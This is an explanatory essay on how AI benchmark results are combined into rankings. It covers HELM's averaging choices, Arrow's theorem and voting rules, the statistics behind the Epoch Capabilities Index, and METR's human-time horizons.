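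The mean score fixes both problems but brings back the problem of scales. In WildBench, the dialogue scenario, other AI models grade each answer from 1 to 10, and Xu and colleagues rescale the grades to run from 0 to 1. A one-point rise in the average grade therefore adds 0.11 to the WildBench score. On GPQA, the reasoning test, the same gain takes about 50 more correct answers out of 448 difficult science questions. The leaderboard counts these two gains equally because both scores run from 0 to 1, not because anyone judged them equally valuable.

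The change may also have made the leaderboard easier to cheat. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculate the smallest number of tasks on which a developer must cheat, by training a model on the test material, to reach first place. They assume that the model comes top on every task it has trained on. On HELM's results for MMLU, an older knowledge test with 57 subjects, the developer of the median model must cheat on 16 subjects under the arithmetic mean and 44.5 under the mean win rate. On BIG-Bench Hard, which has 24 tasks and results for 4,507 models, the figures are 13 and 22. A very high score on one task can raise an average a lot, but it adds at most one win per rival to a win rate.

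Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to cheat on is NP-hard under the mean win rate, meaning that no efficient method is known for the worst cases. This is weak protection because a particular leaderboard may be an easy case, as they acknowledge. Their results also don't cover the trick of entering a weaker copy of one's own model. HELM's team gave up some resistance to cheating so that scores wouldn't change whenever somebody added a model, which seems reasonable for a leaderboard that kept adding them.

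### Arrow's theorem and its escape routes

Combining results from several tasks resembles combining votes from several people. For this reason, *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) suggested replacing the average with voting rules. But Arrow's impossibility theorem, which also came up with Alexander's ranking of agents, limits what voting rules can do. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) restates the theorem with tasks as the voters and models as the candidates.

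Arrow's theorem applies to any rule that ranks three or more models using only their order on each task, and that must produce a consistent ranking for every possible combination of orders. No such rule can meet all three of these conditions: no single task dictates the result; if every task puts A above B, the overall ranking does too; and whether A ranks above B overall depends only on how the tasks order A and B, not on a third model, C. The mean win rate meets the first two conditions and fails the third.

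Majority votes between pairs of systems can satisfy the third condition, but the resulting ranking may be circular. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found an example in HELM's results on formal logic, using accuracy, speed and brevity as the three voters. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity, each by two votes to one. When they searched combinations of accuracy and efficiency metrics, they found such circles in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

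They also found real cases of the problem with model C. On high-school world history, they ranked 15 models by their average place on the same three metrics, and Claude 3 Opus came third. When they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, Claude 3 Opus dropped to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Similar reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to averages of scores, because they use more than the order of the models. Zhang and Hardt looked for a comparable weakness in averages by considering what happens when random answers replace some of a task's correct ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on that task but shouldn't change their order. Suppose A scores 0.90 and 0.60 on two yes-or-no tasks and B scores 0.80 and 0.68, so A leads with an average of 0.75 to 0.74. If coin flips replace half of the answer key on the first task, A's score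 there falls to about 0.70 and B's to about 0.65. The order of the models on each task is the same as before, but B now has the higher average.

Zhang and Hardt applied this to seven suites. For each suite, they searched for the combination of noise that changed the ranking most, then compared the size of that change with how much the order of the models varied between tasks. They measured this variation, or disagreement, on a scale from 0, where all tasks give the same order, to 1, where the orders look random. GLUE had a disagreement of 0.16, and the noise could reverse the order of 11% of its model pairs. OpenLLM, a more varied suite, had a disagreement of 0.82, and the noise could reverse 54%. The two measures had a correlation of 0.96 across the suites. In eleven suites that use win rates, they added lower-ranked models instead of noise and found a weaker correlation of 0.61.

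These are extreme worst cases, because the search could randomise up to 99% of the answers on a task, which nearly deletes it. Some trade-off was also inevitable, since reweighting tasks that all rank the systems the same way can't change the overall ranking. The more informative result is that no real suite did clearly better than a mixture of two useless ones, a single task copied 100 times and a set of random scores. This matters for comparing systems with different functions, because a suite gains breadth by including tasks that rank systems differently, and the more those rankings differ, the more the overall ranking depends on the weights someone chose.

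*Beyond Arrow* is more hopeful. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues point out that Arrow's theorem requires a rule to handle every possible combination of rankings, while real metrics follow patterns. One such pattern is single-peakedness, in which the models can be lined up, for example by size, so that each metric ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. A speed metric may rank the smallest model highest, and an accuracy metric one of the larger ones. If the number of metrics is odd and they all fit one such line, majority voting always gives a consistent order, and adding a model can't reverse it.

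They checked 83 sets of models, most with three to five members, on MMLU. When the metrics were three versions of accuracy, almost every case was single-peaked and majority voting never produced a cycle. With one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, only 40% of cases were single-peaked, although voting still gave a consistent order in 81%. So a consistent ranking is easiest to get when the metrics measure nearly the same thing, but in that case one metric would be enough. A consistent ranking also doesn't settle whether speed and brevity together should outvote accuracy. Majority voting gives each metric one vote, and that is a choice of weights, just as it is in an average.

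### How much a first place means

A small difference on one scenario can decide first place in the HELM Capabilities table. Gemini 2.0 Flash led with a mean score of 0.679, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came second with 0.674. Over five scenarios, that gap adds up to 0.025, which is equivalent to 25 questions out of 1,000 on a single scenario. Xu and colleagues attribute Gemini's lead mainly to its high score on olympiad mathematics. Of the 22 models, Claude was best at general knowledge and graduate-level reasoning, Palmyra-X-004 at following instructions, and DeepSeek v3 at dialogue.

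*Position* (Oh, 2026) proposes three checks on such a lead. The average gap between the two models should be more than a fifth of the standard deviation of the gaps across tasks. The leader should win more than 60% of the tasks. Removing up to a fifth of the tasks should never reverse the order. Gemini fails the second check because Claude wins two of the five scenarios, which leaves Gemini at most three, or 60%.

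Oh applied the checks to ten leaderboards for language, vision, audio and other kinds of data, comparing up to 20 top models on each. In more than half of the comparisons, the model with the better average failed at least one check. On MMLU, failures were most common among the top ten models. Using all 57 subjects instead of 7 didn't reduce the failures, so a shortage of tasks wasn't the cause.

The total depends on Oh's rule that a single failure makes a lead fragile, and the thresholds are conventions. Still, the thresholds are fairly lenient, and on MMLU the share of fragile leads stayed above 30% when Oh varied them one at a time. Oh would keep averages, but recommends that people who have shown only a higher average claim only that.

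### Whether a suite can stand for general ability

Even if a model passed all of these checks on GLUE, it would be unclear what the model was good at. Raji, Bender and colleagues, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that no fixed collection of tasks can represent general ability, whatever formula combines the scores. The title comes from a children's book in which Sesame Street's Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. The museum's rooms have arbitrary themes (one is devoted to carrots), and the last door, labelled "Everything Else", leads outside.

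Raji and colleagues argue that a benchmark suite is finite and closed, while the situations in which people use language or recognise objects are open-ended. Somebody also chose the suite's categories from a particular point of view, so it doesn't represent those situations neutrally. GLUE, for instance, tests knowledge of how English works together with knowledge of the world, as though these were problems of the same kind and size. People then draw conclusions that go well beyond the tasks. Raji and colleagues cite OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who used results on GLUE and on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, to support the claim that artificial general intelligence might arrive soon.

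We can't reject a suite just because it is finite. An opinion poll of a thousand people can tell us about millions, and a driving test on a few streets can tell us how someone will drive on others. But a poll works because the pollster can choose people more or less at random from a known population. Nobody has a list of all language tasks from which to choose nine, so we can't calculate a margin of error when we generalize from GLUE scores to "language understanding". A driving test doesn't need random sampling because we know what drivers will have to do. Raji and colleagues accept benchmarks of that kind. For machine translation, we can ask whether the test resembles the translation people need.

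A better reply is that a suite's average may predict performance on tasks outside the suite, because language models that do well on some tests tend to do well on others. As long as that tendency lasts, the average can be a useful forecast, though it still doesn't measure everything. Raji and colleagues' objection is more damaging to claims that a suite defines general ability than to modest predictions based on it.

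### Choosing one system

Summary scores can be useful even if they don't measure general ability. A company that can pay for only one model has to choose, even if each candidate is better at something. To choose, it must decide, at least implicitly, how much a gain on one task is worth compared with a loss on another. If evaluators don't combine the results, the company has to, probably with less time and less knowledge of the tests.

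AlgoPerf, a benchmark for the algorithms that train neural networks, has an overall score, even though its basic measurement is a training time, as in MLPerf. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) justifies this by calling separate times for each workload "too detailed in most situations", although useful to someone who cares about one workload. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) describes how the score is calculated. For each algorithm, the organisers find the share of workloads on which it finishes within 1.5 times the fastest competitor's time, within 2 times, and so on up to a limit. They plot these shares as a curve, and the score is the area under it, scaled so that an algorithm that is fastest on every workload gets 1.

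This score also depends on which other systems take part, so a new entrant can break a tie between two others. Suppose the limit is 4 times the fastest time, and systems X and Y from the earlier example compete. X takes 10 seconds on task 1 and 40 on task 2, while Y takes 20 on each. Each is fastest on one task and takes twice the fastest time on the other, so both score 0.83. Now system Z joins, finishing task 1 in 5 seconds and failing task 2. X now takes twice the fastest time on both tasks and scores 0.67. Y takes four times the fastest time on task 1, is still fastest on task 2, and scores 0.5.

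A buyer who needs one system doesn't need a complete ranking, or one that suits everyone. *Beyond Arrow* proposes a procedure that can work without one. It first checks whether majority voting gives a consistent order. If not, it checks whether one model beats every other model. If none does, it finds the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it, and the buyer chooses from that group by whatever matters most for the application. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning results, 40 gave a consistent order and another 21 had a model that beat all the rest. In 18 of the remaining 19, the procedure ruled out some of the models.

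The need to choose a machine is therefore a much better reason for giving each buyer a separate score than for giving them all the same one. A laboratory that trains image classifiers all week and a translator once a month can weight MLPerf's published times by those frequencies and add them to get a total for its own workload. A laboratory with the opposite workload can use the same times and rightly buy a different machine. Neither could calculate its total from an overall average alone, because the average doesn't show the separate times.

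## The Epoch Capabilities Index: one scale fitted to many benchmarks

An average like HELM's can fairly compare two language models only if both have taken the same tests, and models released several years apart often haven't. Tests also become less informative as models improve, and tests that are too hard can't distinguish weak models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which GPT-2 and its weaker predecessor would both score zero. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. The Epoch Capabilities Index is meant to put easy tests, hard tests and all the models on one scale. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, developed the method with researchers at Google DeepMind and publishes the scores.

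### A curve for each benchmark

The index adapts item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who had taken exams of different difficulty. An "item" is a single exam question. Each student has an ability, each question has a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies the same idea to AI models and whole benchmarks:

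expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It equals 0.5 when x is 0, so a model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. The slope controls how fast the score rises around that point as capability increases.

Epoch illustrates the slope with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4.

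| Model's capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A model at 150 is 4.6 points above the difficulty of both benchmarks. Multiplying 4.6 by WeirdML's slope gives 0.37, and σ(0.37) is 0.59. With ARC-AGI's slope, the product is 0.97, which gives 0.72.

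A rise from 140 to 150 on the index corresponds to a gain of 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. In a plain average, the ARC-AGI gain would count more than twice as much, but on the index both equal the same ten points. The method tries to make scores on different tests comparable in this way.

A steep benchmark separates models well, but only over a narrow range. By the same formula, a model at 170 should score over 99% on ARC-AGI and 88% on WeirdML, so only WeirdML leaves much room for a stronger model to score higher.

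### Linking models that took different tests

Suppose two tests each have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 50% on test 1 and hasn't taken test 2. Model B scores 73% on test 1 and 27% on test 2. Model C scores 50% on test 2 and hasn't taken test 1.

Since σ(1) is 0.73, B must be 10 points above the difficulty of test 1 and 10 points below the difficulty of test 2. A's level equals the difficulty of test 1 and C's level equals the difficulty of test 2, so C is 20 points above A, although they have no test in common. The formula also predicts that C would score 88% on test 1.

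Nobody knows the slopes or difficulties beforehand, so a computer estimates them together with the capabilities by searching for the values that best fit all the available scores.

The benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units. Only the gap between capability and difficulty enters the formula, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty changes no expected score. Doubling them all and halving every slope also leaves the expected scores unchanged. Epoch fixes the scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as Celsius used the freezing and boiling points of water.

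The *Rosetta Stone* paper used a different convention, with zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande and WinoGrande's slope set to 1. On that scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65. Setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 makes each old unit about 24 points and puts GPT-4 at 125. Because the zero point is a convention, GPT-5's 20% higher score doesn't mean it is 20% more capable than GPT-4, just as 60 °C isn't twice as hot as 30 °C.

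### The 2025 paper and the current index

The 2025 *Rosetta Stone* paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the scores there would be if every model had taken every test. It included only models with at least four scores. The researchers fitted the curves by least squares, choosing the values that minimize the sum of the squared differences between expected and actual scores. They added a small penalty for extreme values.

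In November 2026, Epoch switched to a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each capability instead of a single best one. Epoch publishes the average of that range as the score, with a 90% interval. The new method also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, assuming that scores scatter most around 50% and less near 0% and 100%. If the typical scatter is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50%, it is 6 points at 90%.

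A model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because a score close to either end shows only that the test was much too hard or much too easy. The two anchor models have no interval because their values are fixed by definition. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Epoch AI's *Overview* reports 41 benchmarks.

In September 2026, Alexander Barry and Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 166, while Claude Fable 5.1 had 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 162. Epoch calculated these scores with its earlier method, so the current values may differ. The index also has a weakness similar to that of HELM's win rates. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ* on the index, a model's score may shift slightly when results for other models arrive, because the calculation fits all the results together.

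Choosing the benchmarks still amounts to choosing weights. Ordinary item response theory works with individual questions, but Epoch treats each benchmark as one item because question-level results often aren't available. The *Rosetta Stone* paper points out that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would roughly double its weight, even though the questions stayed the same.

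### Evidence for a single dimension

Giving each model a single capability score makes sense only if models that do well on some tests also tend to do well on others. Epoch AI checked this for 15 benchmarks by comparing how each pair ranked the models that had taken both. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and one near 0 means they are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and almost as high, at 0.68, for benchmarks in different categories, such as a mathematics test and a coding test. However, some pairs had only five models in common.

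Another way to look for a common dimension is principal component analysis. Its first component is the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, this component captures about half the variance. Its largest weights are all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 to 0.30, so it is close to a plain average. The analysis filled in missing scores with estimates from similar models, which may have made the pattern look tidier than it is.

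Studies with different models find the same pattern. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that the leading factor in Ilić and Gignac's study of 591 models accounted for about 66% of the variance. In people, a general factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance across a range of cognitive tests. Ilić and Gignac nevertheless called their factor "achievement" rather than "intelligence" because it looked more like acquired knowledge than an ability to solve new problems.

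Some of this agreement only reflects progress over time. A model from 2025 will score higher than one from 2019 on almost any test, so scores on two tests can be correlated across such models even if the tests measure quite different things. Krakauer estimated how much this matters using 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance. After Krakauer removed the average improvement with release date, it still accounted for 77%, and every pair of benchmarks remained positively correlated. This is fairly good evidence that models released at about the same time also differ in something general.

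The single number also fits the data well. The *Rosetta Stone* formula accounted for 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. The researchers fitted the curves to these same scores, so this is a weaker result than predicting new scores would be.

### Evidence for more than one

Epoch also found a second, much smaller pattern in its component analysis. Models at one end do well on long computer tasks, such as office work or playing the factory-building game Factorio, but worse on vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five models furthest toward this end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five furthest toward the other end were all from OpenAI. Epoch named the component "Claudiness". Its size was only borderline significant compared with random data, but it matches Anthropic's known emphasis on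 coding.

The *Rosetta Stone* paper found something similar in the scores its formula predicted badly. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than expected from its capability number, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower.

Krakauer's title refers to the drop in the first component's share of the variance, from 92% to 64%, after models that reason at length arrived. The earlier period included only eight models, and the later one only four. Four models can differ from their average in at most three independent ways, so the first component would capture at least a third of the variance even if the tests were unrelated. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a second factor. When Krakauer pooled the models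 from all periods, the first component still captured more than 90% of the variance.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) suspects that the general factor is partly a stand-in for model size. Larger models, like newer ones, tend to do better on everything. The average rank correlation among 19 language and reasoning tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 when Kearns controlled for size.

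Kearns also fitted several statistical models to the same results. A conventional one, which assumes a straight-line relation between ability and score, produced one dominant factor that explained 72% of the variance the tasks shared. A version with a logistic curve and model size included produced two large factors, which explained 41% and 36%. Leaving out model size barely changed that split (41% and 37%). The second large factor therefore seems to come mostly from the change of curve, so the number of dimensions depends partly on the curve a researcher picks.

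A single scale fits people and language models together much less well than it fits language models alone. Most people do almost perfectly on ARC-AGI's puzzles and close to chance on GPQA's graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse, so no single ranking of people and models can reproduce both results. In 2026, other researchers extended the index to four abilities, which they called fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (completing long tasks independently) and legacy question answering. They also added human groups as test-takers, from average people to committees of experts. The best AI models ranked above every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning. On fluid intelligence, they probably beat average people but not experts.

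The four-ability version predicted left-out scores much better than a single scale did, but it needed extra assumptions. Only 6% of the possible scores existed, and repeated runs at first produced different sets of abilities. The researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as less skilled people at everything, and that new models in a series probably improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six. These results support the idea that people and models differ along more than one dimension, but they are weak evidence that there are exactly four.

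### Why the scores rise together

Epoch considers two explanations, "deep" and "contingent", for the strong general component. If the deep explanation is right, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves their results on everything. If the contingent explanation is right, mathematics, coding and the rest are separate abilities that need separate work, but developers improve them all at once because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way.

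DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict text from the web, yet they beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

Claudiness is some evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic's focus on coding apparently didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence. That evidence isn't decisive either, because training a model on one industry's tasks might also make it better at other industries' tasks.

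A good test would be a benchmark of something unusual that no developer had trained for. If it ranked models in roughly the same order as the index, that would favour the deep explanation. But outsiders don't know what the models have trained on, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes two partial attempts. Models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that developers probably didn't train them on. On MirrorCode, a test of rebuilding large software packages, they do nearly as well in rarely used programming languages as in common ones. So some skills clearly transfer, but logic puzzles and programming are close to what developers train models to do.

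If the index reflects one underlying ability, a model that scores 170 should also do well at tasks nobody has tested, which is what Reynolds means by a projectible result. If developers are instead just working on many kinds of task at once, the index is a reliable guide only to those kinds of task, and it could stop working if developers began to specialise.

### What fixes the size of a point

Epoch's *FAQ* calls the scale linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the data don't support this, because the equal steps come from the choice of the logistic curve.

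On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, going from a score of 50% to 88% takes 2 units of capability, and going from 88% to 98% takes almost another 2. On a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the second gain would be only about a quarter as large as the first. Benchmark results could in principle show which curve is better, but so far they haven't. Lewis cites a comparison in the *Rosetta Stone* paper in which the logistic curve accounted for 86.4% of the variation in scores and the cut-off line for 86.8%.

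IQ has the same problem. Traditional IQ tests rank people and then spread the ranks along a bell curve, so going from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 are equal increases in intelligence only by definition. Perrier classed ability scores from item response theory as an interval scale, but that depends on the model using the right curve to relate ability to the chance of a correct answer.

Lewis thinks that choosing a different reasonable curve would change the gaps between closely matched models, but that a chart of the index over time would look similar. The chart looks similar even if we plot only each model's rank, because ranks and index scores have a correlation of about 0.97. Lewis doesn't recommend using ranks, though, since a company could make progress look explosive by releasing one big improvement as a hundred small ones.

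A more serious worry is the assumption that all benchmark curves have the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched. Suppose AI progress is slowing down, but each new benchmark covers a smaller range of ability between scores of 0% and 100%. Models would still climb each benchmark quickly, and progress would seem steady. The statistical method can detect this only because it relies on the same-shape assumption. Benchmark designers make the problem more likely because they naturally choose questions that separate the models available at the time.

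The alternatives to Epoch's assumption have drawbacks. Mokken scaling, a method from psychology, allows each test to have its own shape of curve, but then the results show only which model is better and not by how much. The Rasch model is stricter and requires all items to have the same slope. It is mathematically the same as the Bradley–Terry method behind Arena's ratings, with models matched against questions instead of each other. One more unit on its scale always multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor, so equal steps are equal in that sense. But doubling the odds of getting a mathematics question right needn't always be the same improvement in mathematical ability.

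People's impressions don't clearly support the scale either. The *Rosetta Stone* paper notes that many users were less impressed by the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than by the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although its formula made the later step possibly twice as large. The researchers suggest that GPT-5 seemed less dramatic because so many models came out in between, and that data on the older models were sparse. Lewis sees no reason to expect the scale's intervals to match impressions.

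This affects claims about how fast AI is improving. Epoch AI found that growth in the best index score sped up by 90% in April 2024, and it puts the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason at length. Lewis suggests that a change in the tests could make steady progress look like an acceleration. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are what the new reasoning models do best. The slopes of these benchmarks were also about 1.5 times as steep on average as those of earlier ones. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, since a real acceleration measured with steeper benchmarks would look the same.

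METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found a similar acceleration in time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long humans take, that it has a 50% chance of completing. This finding may not be independent confirmation, however. Lewis suspects that METR's longer tasks also separate models more sharply than its shorter ones, which could produce the same artefact.

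Time horizons have grown exponentially, while the index has grown roughly linearly. Lewis thinks both show the same progress on different scales. A model's time horizon roughly doubles with each additional 6% of METR's tasks it completes, so steady gains in score produce exponential gains in time horizon. If capability were proportional to time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5, at 293 minutes, to Opus 4.6, at 719, would be larger than all previous progress in AI. Lewis finds this hard to believe and suggests that time horizons grow exponentially because people take exponentially longer as tasks get harder for them.

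This criticism doesn't undermine the order of the models, at least where their scores are clearly apart, or the distinction between large and small gaps. Lewis accepts that capability is closer to linear in the index than in an absurd alternative such as the index raised to the 250th power. The criticism doesn't undermine predictions about the benchmarks either. Epoch AI publishes a chart that converts index values into expected scores, and a model at 150 should get about 72% on ARC-AGI whether or not 150 measures an amount of capability. Lewis also draws an analogy with temperature. Early mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed slightly between their fixed points, and scientists resolved this by improving their instruments and their theory of heat together, but AI has no comparable theory of capability.

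### Separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity

Epoch also publishes indices for particular domains. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the mathematics and software indices keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index but recalculate models' capabilities from that domain's benchmarks alone. A model needs results on at least two of those benchmarks. The cybersecurity index requires a separate calculation with 34 extra benchmarks, because the general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks.

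A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall has the mathematics results expected of a model with an overall score of 160. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 in software. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models had scored above their overall level in software across most generations. They had scored below it in mathematics, though Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their overall scores.

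Astra's scores show how it compares with other language models in each domain, not whether it is better at mathematics than at programming. Similarly, a student can be in the top 1% of a class in French and the top 10% in physics without knowing more French than physics, and it isn't clear what that comparison would mean.

The domain indices can't show that two domains are progressing at the same rate either. Epoch rescales each one so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. If AI had improved three times as much in mathematics as in software between those two models, both indices would still rise by 20 points. The indices can show a sudden jump in one domain, or a developer's models moving from below average to above average in it. But if the long-run trends in mathematics and software look equally steep, that is a result of the scaling.

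### Systems that share no tests

In the example with models A, B and C, A and C could be compared only because B had taken both tests. Without B, adding 50 points to both C's capability and test 2's difficulty would change no expected score. Adding more models that had taken only one of the tests wouldn't help. The index can't include a Waymo taxi because the taxi has no test in common with any language model. The formula also requires scores between 0 and 1, so it can't use crashes per million miles. Epoch leaves out Arena-style ratings for the same reason.

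Speech recognisers are a harder case because some general models can also be tested on speech. Phi 4 Multimodal and OpenAI's recogniser Whisper have both been run on the short English speech test, and Phi 4 can also be run on the mathematics and reasoning tests used for language models. Someone could convert word error rates into scores between 0 and 1, add several speech tests to the index and calculate a capability for Whisper. But that number would also imply an expected score on GPQA, and Whisper can't answer science questions. To belong on the same scale, systems therefore need a shared test, and their other abilities also have to rise and fall together, as they mostly do among language models.

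Someone would also have to decide how to treat the tests that Whisper can't take. Epoch's *FAQ* says that highly specialised models may get low scores even if they are very capable in their own domain. But as Lewis understands it, the index leaves out vision benchmarks when a model has no vision. Lewis compares this to deciding whether a blind person should get zero on the visual parts of an IQ test. Whisper would score a little below Phi 4 if the index left out the mathematics tests in the same way, and far below it if they counted as zero. Benchmark data can't settle which is right, because that depends on whether a speech recogniser ought to be able to do mathematics.

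## METR's time horizon: human working time as the unit

Epoch's index could link models A and C only because model B had taken both of their tests. People can link a much wider range of systems in the same way, since they write software, drive cars, solve mathematics problems and make coffee. METR uses this to measure AI systems in minutes of human work. Its metric, the 50% time horizon, is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a system has a 50% chance of completing. Two systems that take different tests can then be compared on the same scale, if we know how long people take to do each system's tasks.

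A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works on them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents typically complete tasks several times faster than people do. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average across tasks, so a model's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

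### The formula

METR relates success to task length with this formula:

chance of success = σ(slope × log₂(horizon / task length))

Here σ is the same S-shaped curve that Epoch uses, and log₂ counts the doublings between the task's length and the horizon. METR bases a task's difficulty on how long people take to complete it, whereas Epoch infers a benchmark's difficulty from AI models' scores.

The slope determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. It averaged about 0.6 on METR's original software and research tasks. Suppose a system with a 60-minute horizon attempts a 240-minute task. The task is two doublings beyond the horizon, so log₂(60/240) is −2. Multiplying by the slope gives −1.2, and σ(−1.2) is 0.23, so the system completes such tasks about 23% of the time.

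| Task length (minutes) | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 | 77% |
| 30 | 65% |
| 60 | 50% |
| 120 | 35% |
| 240 | 23% |

On the same curve, the system reaches 80% success only on tasks of 12 minutes or less, and 99% only on tasks of about 18 seconds. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, one of the original study's main authors, warns that nobody can properly estimate a 99% horizon yet. Doing so would require about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with almost no mistakes in the tasks.

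Even METR's published 80% horizons are disputed. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that they are about ten times too long, because METR's method doesn't model how much tasks differ in difficulty. In a March 2026 research note for METR, Alexander Barry tried other plausible curves and found they could raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%. The two reanalyses shift the 80% horizons in opposite directions, so the 50% horizon is the safer figure to use.

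### Whose minutes they are

METR's current set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and computer programs score the results. METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience to attempt the tasks, then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. They are new to each project, so their times are closer to a freelancer's than to those of someone who already knows the code.

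METR reports measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks expected to take eight hours or more and estimates the rest. Barry found that 80% of the times from individual attempts fell within about a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of the estimates within a factor of four. The lengths of the tasks that look longest are probably overestimated, because the highest values in noisy data tend to be too high, and this inflates the horizons of the strongest models. One of Barry's corrections lowers those horizons by about 30%, but he can't rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%.

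METR also ignores failed human attempts, arguing that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for the failures and found horizons 28–47% longer. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

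Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the human sample is very small and biased, and concludes that we learn almost nothing of substance from the benchmark. That conclusion is too strong for the growth rate, because multiplying every horizon by the same factor doesn't change how fast they double. The objection is stronger against comparisons between kinds of work. If METR's programmers take twice as long as typical programmers, but the people timed on driving or mathematics work at a typical speed, then the programming horizons will be twice as long as they should be relative to the others.

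### Nine benchmarks in minutes

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the unit beyond METR's own tasks. It used public scores from nine existing benchmarks rather than new experiments, and estimated how long people would need for the tasks.

The human times came from different sources. For SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing software bugs, annotators had estimated how long an engineer familiar with the code would take. For OSWorld, which tests whether a model can operate a computer by looking at the screen, METR used the lengths of human demonstrations divided by 0.72, because people completed only 72% of the tasks. A 10-minute demonstration therefore counts as about 14 minutes. For MATH, a set of competition problems, Kwa built an app and answered questions himself.

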